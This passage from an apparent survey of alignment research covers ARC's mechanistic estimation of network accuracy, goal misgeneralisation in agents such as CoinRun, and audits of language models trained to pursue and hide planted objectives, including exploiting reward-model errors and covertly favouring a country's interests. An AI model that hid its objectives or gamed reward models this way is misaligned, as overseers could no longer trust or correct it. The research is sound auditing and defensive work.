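The first is *error against compute*, the average squared error of the estimate for a given number of operations. The baseline is random sampling. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random runs give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and a mechanistic estimate would have to be as accurate with the same amount of computing. A single estimate might be right by luck, so ARC averages the error over many versions of the network made, for instance, by adding noise to the weights.

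The second is *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves:

total surprise = surprise within the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

If an analyst checks a fact that had one chance in two of being true, the check adds one bit to the total. A fact with one chance in 2¹¹ adds 11 bits. ARC calls an understanding full when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights, which can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

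### A network with ten parameters

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent, so they read one number at a time and update a few hidden units after each. The smallest has two hidden units and reads two numbers, so it only has to find which is smaller.

ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. After the first number x, its hidden units are

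p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x)

and after the second number y they become

p′ = ReLU(y − p + q), q′ = ReLU(−y + p − q)

The first position then scores p′ − q′ and the second scores q′ − p′.

| Input | p, q | p′, q′ | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | First position |
| 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | Second position |

It works for every pair because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Therefore p − q = x, and the two scores are y − x and x − y.

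The trained network is slightly less regular. The second position's lead over the first has the form

a₀x − a₁y

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. Four regions lie entirely on one side of the line x = y, and there the analyst only has to check which coefficient is larger. The other two regions contain the line, so the network can be accurate in them only if the coefficients are almost equal. They agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

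This gives the error rate. The line where the network changes its answer is tilted away from x = y by about 1/4,096 of a radian. Because ARC draws both inputs from a standard normal distribution, all directions from the origin are equally likely. The network is therefore wrong only in two thin wedges, which take up

2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

of the full circle. This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured, and random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

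The surprise adds up as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The estimate is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains after these checks. ARC considers it plausible that training also used about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to make the coefficients agree. This figure is ARC's judgement rather than a measurement, so the claim of full understanding is less exact than it looks from the arithmetic.

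### Where the explanations run out

ARC explained the small network region by region. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so explaining a longer network this way would take more bits than its weights contain.

ARC next analysed a network that takes three numbers as input and has four hidden units and 32 parameters. It is right 98.5% of the time, while a hand-built version is right 99.99% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to treat groups of regions together, and their estimates were about as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but are less sure than with the first one.

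The third network reads ten numbers and has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters. Its accuracy is 95.3%. ARC found that two of the units, here called u and v, keep track of the largest number so far. When the network reads a new number x, they become approximately

u′ = u + v

v′ = ReLU(x − u − v)

On the numbers 3, 5 and 4, the pair (u, v) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). The sum u + v is always the largest number so far, and v is how much the latest number raised it. Three more units build on these two, and two of those three compute what the maximum would be without one particular earlier number. This helps with the task because the maximum without the largest number is the second-largest. The researchers extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is 99% accurate.

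The hand-built network needs 22 hidden units, while the trained one does the task with 16. Most of the 11 remaining units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the hand-built version. The approximations also get worse as the units become more complicated. ARC's researchers can explain how a network might do this task, but they can't derive from the weights why the trained one gets about one input in 21 wrong.

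ARC therefore publicly challenged others to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically and do as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. It would regard success on this network, or on most of the larger AlgZoo networks, as a major breakthrough. Martin Keane, a reader who took up the challenge, found that the network's accuracy rises to 100% if every input except the two largest is zero. He also fixed which ReLUs are active at each step, so he could combine many steps into a single matrix. Keane was not sure that his work met the challenge's terms. His method starts from known patterns of active ReLUs, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce from the weights how often each pattern occurs.

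### The matching sampling principle

ARC's larger conjecture is that analysis can always do at least as well as random sampling. In simplified form, the *matching sampling principle* holds that every network architecture has an estimator that takes the weights, a short explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε, and satisfies two conditions:

running time ≤ (a constant) × (1/ε²) × (time for one run of the network)

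squared error ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output)

The estimator's targets for computation and expected error are those of averaging 1/ε² random runs. The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC does not formally define. The explanation is allowed to be about as long as the list of weights. To keep it from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

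The argument for the principle is that a difference too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose we expect a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs to output 1 half the time, but it does so only 49% of the time. Sampling would detect this after about 10,000 runs. The cause might be that only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An estimator given this fact can check those combinations and get the exact answer. The argument is persuasive for examples like this one, but it isn't a proof. It also shows only that a good explanation exists, so ARC has a stronger version in which a second program builds the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training does.

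The best evidence so far comes from networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of such networks without running them. If a unit has weights 3 and 4 and its inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, their weighted sum is also normal, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output after the ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. In later layers the distributions are only approximately normal, so the method carries numbers called cumulants from layer to layer. These describe the means, the variances and correlations, and increasingly fine departures from the normal shape.

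Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested the method on ReLU networks. At a width of 256, the best versions were faster than sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to code unoptimised for the hardware.

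None of this yet solves the AlgZoo challenge, because training creates specific patterns that a method designed for random weights does not track. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

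ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also extends the approach to other random problems, and reports estimates that compete with sampling on random logic puzzles, among other cases. In 2026 ARC announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on random networks. ARC still lacks a way to find the structure in a trained network and pass it to the estimator. In the personal essay *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers admits that they have not yet found a non-trivial problem of this type that they fully understand, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

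### What a proof or an estimate could show about rare failures

A guarantee of 95.31% accuracy for the largest-of-four network allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million possible inputs. The real networks make about 13,000 mistakes on average. This proof could not reveal a planted fault that affected only 500 inputs. A proof can provide information about a rare failure only if the gap between its bound and the true accuracy is smaller than the failure rate, or if it addresses that failure directly.

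An estimate can give much smaller numbers. In an example from ARC, an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which has a probability of one in a million. If an analyst knows from the structure of the network that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this out, whereas about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

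The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they share a cause, they might always occur together, and the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A proof that assumed nothing about how the conditions are related could show only that the probability is at most one in a million. This bound is far weaker than the estimate, but it would hold whether or not the conditions were independent.

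ARC accepts that such assumptions can fail. It argues that each failure has a reason, and that adding this reason to the explanation would correct the estimate. That may be true, but engineers who have not found the reason could still be falsely reassured by a small estimate.

In random networks the assumptions seem to hold well. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computing as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer, about one in 570,000. If estimates like this worked during training, developers could use them to train a network to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in the training runs.

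A trained network could also be harder to analyse than a random one if its weights hide the algorithm they implement. Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC's researcher points out that if training hid an algorithm in this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless. Nobody has shown that ordinary training does this, but because it might, ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training. An outside examiner who receives only the finished model would not have that record.

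### Whether this standard is too strict

By ARC's standard, an explanation of a network's performance must estimate that performance, and almost no published explanation of a language model would pass. Some are still useful. Gao and colleagues' account of bracket counting correctly predicted which lists would confuse a model, although it gave no figure for the model's accuracy. It is also fair to ask why anyone should work hard to deduce that a network is 95.3% accurate when a few thousand runs would show it.

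ARC replies to the second point that estimating average accuracy is practice for estimating quantities that sampling can't, such as the probability of a rare catastrophe. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC presents the matching sampling principle as part of this work, and the accompanying summary suggests that it could give mechanistic interpretability a formal definition with direct practical value. ARC now focuses less on surprise accounting than on matching the error of sampling, which it considers easier, and it expects that partial success could be useful.

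The standard is too strict for judging whether an explanation is worth having, but much more reasonable for judging whether it is complete, which someone needs to know before claiming that a network contains no unwanted mechanism. Researchers studying the 432-parameter network, for example, had found readable features and used them to build a more accurate network. Without the demand for an estimate, they might well have considered the original network explained. ARC argues that researchers who hope to understand language models fully should first be able to do so for networks of this size, since language models can easily do the same tasks. That argument doesn't apply to engineers who only need to detect a known fault.

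In another respect the standard is weaker than most interpretability researchers want, because no person has to understand the explanation. ARC expects that the explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard to read, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the answer. People would still have to define the event whose probability they want. ARC's plan relies on a separate detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or not, and ARC acknowledges that a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it.

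## Inferring what goal a system pursues

A network can be accurate in every test and still pursue the wrong goal, as the hospital robot did when it steered by the lamps. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a network is trained for from what, if anything, the network itself optimises for. Training optimises every network for something, such as a low error rate on images, but an image classifier generally doesn't run any optimisation of its own. They call a trained network that does a *mesa-optimiser* and ask what its objective would be.

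### What it means to have a goal

People use the phrase "has a goal" in at least three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

In the loosest sense, a goal is a compact way to predict behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the view that an observer may credit a system with goals when doing so helps to predict what it does. For example, an observer can predict thousands of different routes from the single assumption that a robot is heading for the lit lamp. The evidence for such a goal is that the observer predicts behaviour better with it than without it, especially in new situations.

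On a stricter reading, a system has a goal only if it represents the outcome internally and uses that representation to plan its actions. An analyst has to find the representation, change it, and check that the system's actions change to match. A table listing the best chess move for every position would have the goal of winning on the looser reading but not on this one, because it does no planning.

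A system may also have several tendencies rather than a single goal, and which one it follows may depend on the circumstances. A mouse might run to cheese when the cheese is close and to a familiar corner when it isn't. The analyst then needs to test the mouse in many different situations to find out which circumstances bring out which tendency.

### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain a system's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced early algorithms for this in 2000, recognised that many rewards fit the same policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. Some of the ambiguity is harmless because, for example, doubling every reward leaves the order of preferences unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch the system act optimally in enough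 different environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a worse kind, which arises when the agent makes mistakes. They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns a reward into a policy π and includes all the agent's biases and errors:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Take a beginner who loses most of her chess games. Each row of this table produces exactly the same moves:

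| Reward | Planner | What it implies about her play |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | Aims for high reward, with a beginner's errors | She wants to win and plays badly |
| Zero for everything | Plays these moves whatever the reward | She wants nothing |
| 1 for each move she in fact plays, 0 for any other | Takes the highest immediate reward | Every move was perfect |
| −1 for each move she in fact plays, 0 for any other | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Every move was the worst possible |
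| Losing | Aims for low reward, with a beginner's errors | She wants to lose but works against herself |

Any reward fits her play, given a suitable planner. Scientists face a similar problem, since endless theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity doesn't help identify her reward.

They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Applying the planner to the reward generates the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three middle rows come close to this minimum because a program for each needs only the policy and a few extra lines. The last row is about as simple as the first because it differs only by two changes of sign.

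The first row, which most people would consider correct, probably takes a longer program because it has to specify which moves were errors and how bad they were, and the moves alone don't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and that people sometimes change their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. They add that thousands of years of thought about human rationality have not produced a simple way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

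If the argument is right, preferring simpler explanations favours the absurd ones and doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. The practical consequences could be serious because, without assumptions about the planner, whatever an assistant does for the chess player, some reward fits her behaviour and makes the assistant's shortfall at least half the worst possible.

One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their result applies to languages in which operations like finding a maximum or reversing a sign are short to write, as they are in most ordinary languages.

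People infer each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone, such as that somebody who pays for chess lessons would like to win. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them will suffice, given enough data.

A further limit, more important to someone examining a trained network, is that Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy. Every row of the table therefore predicts the same moves, but the rows differ in which moves count as mistakes. That difference matters to a teacher who wants to help the player, or to anyone who wants to know how she will play once she improves. An examiner who has seen a robot in one building and wants to predict its behaviour in another has an easier problem, because the examiner can use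 a new observation to decide between candidate goals. The examiner can also look inside the robot's controller, although deciding which internal quantity counts as its goal takes assumptions too.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this easier problem with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps. In these levels the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and the agent was rewarded only for reaching it. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place.

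On the test levels, the agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, still getting past the obstacles. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. It differs from reward hacking because the agent scores poorly on the reward, and the designers may have specified that reward perfectly.

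An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues treated the coin as invisible to estimate how often such an agent would miss it, and found that the trained agent missed it less often. The coin may therefore have influenced the trained agent slightly. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, says it is plausible that a similar agent's advantage of 3.63% came only from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

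A short calculation shows why the training levels revealed nothing about the agent's goal. Suppose an examiner gives "reach the coin" and "go right" a probability of 50% each. On a thousand training levels the two goals predict the same moves, so watching the agent complete them all leaves the probabilities at 50%. The examiner then moves the coin on one level, and the agent runs past it to the right. If this move has a probability of 0.9 under "go right" and 0.1 under "reach the coin", the probability of "go right" becomes

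(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second level with the same result would raise it to 98.8%.

The answer depends on which goals the examiner considered. "Go to the wall at the end" also predicts that the agent will run past the coin. If the examiner had started with all three goals at one third each, "go right" and "go to the wall" would now each have a probability of 47%, and "reach the coin" would have 5%. The answer also depends on the agent's competence, since the figure of 0.1 assumes that an agent that wants the coin will rarely miss it. An examiner who thought the agent might want the coin but always misjudge its position would learn nothing from the move. The calculation would also be unreliable for a model that researchers have trained to conceal its objective, because the model might act differently in a test.

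Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent's goal was to go right or to go to the wall by letting it pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and it went through and kept moving right every time.

This test also showed that looking for goals inside a system can mislead. The agent was trained using an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. An analyst who took these estimates for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall or come back to it.

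It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 cases they counted, so it followed the colour rather than the shape. In a third game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half the keys.

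Varying the coin's position in training largely prevents the failure in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the original failure, then trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level. That agent learned to find coins throughout the level. The remedy is easy to apply, but designers have to know that they need to vary the coin's position.

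### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned the idea of a goal as a compact predictor into a number. The examiner chooses a candidate goal and gives each outcome a utility U, a number for how well it meets that goal. For a single decision, a model agent then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βU), where β controls how strongly it favours high utility. The examiner adjusts β to fit the real system's behaviour as closely as possible and compares the result with random guessing among the n available actions:

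goal-directedness = average of [log P(action) − log(1/n)]

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the score is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. If the mouse's choices can't affect whether it gets the cheese, the score is also 0.

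A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes to it, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the behaviour relates to the cheese by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for avoidance. For the same reason, the score falls when a task becomes easier. When they enlarged the goal area in a small grid world, even an optimal policy scored lower for reaching it, since more policies would have done well by chance.

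The measure can't distinguish goals that always coincide, so "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" would receive the same score in CoinRun's training levels. The score also depends on which outcomes the examiner measures. Any policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing those actions, much like the third row of the chess table. If the examiner doesn't measure the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence of a goal, not as evidence that the system has none.

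Langosco and colleagues used a related test to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability. It compares how well two kinds of model explain a path through a grid: agents that head for some square, and "devices" that react to what is in front of them by a fixed rule. The test gave a 99.99% probability of an agent for paths to the correct goal and for paths to the goal's former location. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random elsewhere. The researchers constructed these paths themselves and acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

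Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may or may not still go there if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Adding a condition always produces a slightly different goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to choose between the versions. They conclude that a goal-directedness score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. They also point out that the formal models assume a single agent in an otherwise random environment. The calculation soon becomes intractable with two mice that respond to each other.

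The score is relative to the candidate goals, but a relative answer is often enough. The hospital's engineers need to know whether "go to the lit lamp" predicts the robot's behaviour better than "go to the calling ward". They don't need to distinguish between finer versions of these goals if those versions lead to the same behaviour wherever the robot will work. The score's dependence on the candidates is a more serious problem when nobody can list the places where a system will work.

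### Editing the cheese in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In new mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner.

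Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Always predicting that the network would go to the cheese was correct in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from that square to the cheese, was correct in 82.4%. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even after controlling for the number of steps. This supports the view that a goal is a set of tendencies that depend on context, although the three distances leave many of the network's choices unexplained.

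About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of values. In 11 channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

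The researchers could also steer the network by setting one of its 32,768 activations to a high value, which often made it head for the corresponding part of the maze. The average probability of each move along the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

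Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations, but their results show more directly that the channels represent where the cheese is. Editing them had an effect like moving the cheese, and the network sometimes ignored the edited position just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. In another experiment, they subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese while the network ran. The network then went for the cheese less often, but in many cases it behaved as if it could no longer see any. Adding the difference did not make the network go for the cheese more often, though one might expect it to if the difference controlled the strength of a desire. The experiments therefore show how the network locates one of its targets, but not what determines whether it goes to the cheese or the corner.

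### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level impossible, and it helps to plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network with no built-in model of the game had learned to plan. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

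Researchers trained small probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network started with a direct route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the plans decoded by the probes became more accurate, which suggests that the network used the time to improve them.

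Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route and added the probes' directions to the activations, marking squares on the short route as "never" and pointing the agent towards the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent did so in 90–99% of trials for the player's route and 56–81% for a box's route. When they added random directions of similar size instead, the success rates were 28–34% for the player's route and 4–32% for a box's.

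Work on a similar network supports these results. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a representation that predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. They also saw that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out the algorithm. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values at obstacles erase the last steps of a blocked route so another can form.

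This is strong evidence about plans, but much weaker evidence about goals. In Bush and colleagues' successful trials, the edits made the agent take a worse route without changing where the boxes ended up, which was still on the targets. The experiments were not designed to show what the network treats as a target. If every target in training shared some incidental feature, the network might be pursuing that feature, and its plans would look the same. Finding out would require a test like the one with the moved coin. Still, a decoded plan can suggest what to test, because the squares from which the network plans backwards are good candidates for its goal.

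### Telling a wrong goal from a wrong belief

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of evidence to study OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, so, unlike the CoinRun agent, it was not relying on a particular direction.

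When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. The model might have a goal of collecting keys, or it might have the intended goal and a false belief that the key would be useful.

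Arghal and colleagues also used probes to decode the model's internal map of the grid. The map gave only the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. A move that looks wrong on the real grid may therefore be sensible on the model's map. Decoding the map helps an examiner avoid mistaking an error in it for a different goal, but it can't show whether the model predicted that the key would open something.

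### The comparison with natural selection

An examiner's conclusions also depend on how likely an unintended goal was before any test. Some researchers argue from human evolution that such goals are likely, a comparison that Langosco and colleagues trace back to at least 2016. The comparison supports the concern that Hubinger and colleagues raise about mesa-optimisers, because evolution is an optimising process that produced creatures that plan for their own ends.

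Natural selection favoured ancestors who left the most surviving offspring, yet most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. They want things such as food, sex and love, which used to lead to offspring fairly reliably. Many people now use contraception, which separates sex from reproduction, much as moving the coin separated the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that substitutes like these are often easier to learn than the original goal and give more frequent feedback. They cite Singh and colleagues, who found that an agent with limited experience or computing power can do better on the true reward by learning to pursue a substitute.

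Critics argue that evolution and neural network training differ too much for a comparison between them to be informative. Selection changes genomes, which affect how a brain grows and learns, and experience then shapes what the person wants. Training directly changes the weights that compute a network's behaviour. The gradient also supplies information about every weight, whereas selection depends only on who survives and reproduces. On this view, learning within one person's lifetime is a closer parallel to training than evolution is.

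Our ancestors had no concept of genes, so natural selection could not strengthen a desire to spread them. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what people want from AI systems. That should make it easier to instill the intended goal through training, although a model can represent a goal without pursuing it.

These objections seriously weaken evolution as a guide to how often training goes wrong, because it is a single case and differs from training in ways that probably matter. But they don't show that training is safe from the same failure. The CoinRun agent learned an unintended goal through gradient-based training of its weights, so there is reason to take the possibility seriously even without the comparison to evolution. Unlike natural selection, developers can look for situations in which two goals would lead to different behavior and add them to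 the training before they release the system.

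## Auditing language models for planted hidden objectives

Langosco and colleagues were able to show that their CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal because they knew the intended one and thought of moving the coin. An auditor of a language model may not know which goal to suspect or which situation would reveal it, and has no known answer to check a conclusion against. Researchers therefore practise on models whose objectives are known. One group trains a model to pursue an objective and hide it, and other people or programs try to identify it. Researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. The investigation is called an *alignment audit*, a structured search for undesired or hidden objectives.

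### A game with four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an audit in which the planted objective was to get high scores from a *reward model*, a network that imitates human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

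At that point the model might have had only 47 unrelated habits, so the researchers tested it on errors they had not trained it to exploit. It exploited those too. The only link between these behaviours was the model's knowledge that reward models favoured them, so the researchers concluded that it was aiming for a high score. Like moving the coin, this test can distinguish the two explanations, which predict different behaviour only on the untrained errors. The model readily admitted its aim at first, so the researchers also trained it to conceal that aim.

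Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had a representative sample of its training data, and the fourth had none. After a period of open investigation, each team learned about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

The successful teams all found the small set of documents about reward-model errors. They could then read the full list or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. One researcher on the best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features activated and which training texts activated them most.

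Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to that sentence worked as well as the autoencoder, which had seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding. The autoencoder did have an advantage when the investigation started from an odd answer. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes, but the autoencoder showed that features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote one. By switching those features on and off, the researchers showed that those features caused the model to add the chocolate.

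Some methods needed no access to the model's internals. When auditors began the model's reply with words suggesting private notes, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. The model also produced hints of its hidden objective when auditors had it write the user's turns, because it had been trained to hide the objective only in the assistant's turns.

Only one team lacked the data, so the game can't show how much the data mattered. Anthropic also warns that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real model's fault.

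### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

An AI agent can repeat an audit without remembering the answer, which people can't do. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an agent as the auditor in *AuditBench* and gave it many more models to investigate. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

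The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that described it. Many of the models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained each model to conceal it, using one of two methods. The weaker method trained the model to imitate replies rewritten to remove the confession. The stronger method also penalised the original confessions. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting and two kinds of secrecy training give 56 models.

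The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each run by submitting ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each target model with each tool, or 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to chat | How it works | Successful runs |
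|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the target | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | The target continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | The target continues replies whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
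| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, and in 82.6% with the stronger training. On conversation-trained models with the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

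A likely reason is that a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to write another such document when it continues raw text. The tool may therefore be detecting how the researchers planted the behaviour, much as the human teams found the documents about reward models.

Tools that read or change activations helped with only one group of models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with weaker secrecy training, but made little difference on conversation-trained models with weaker secrecy training. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained models.

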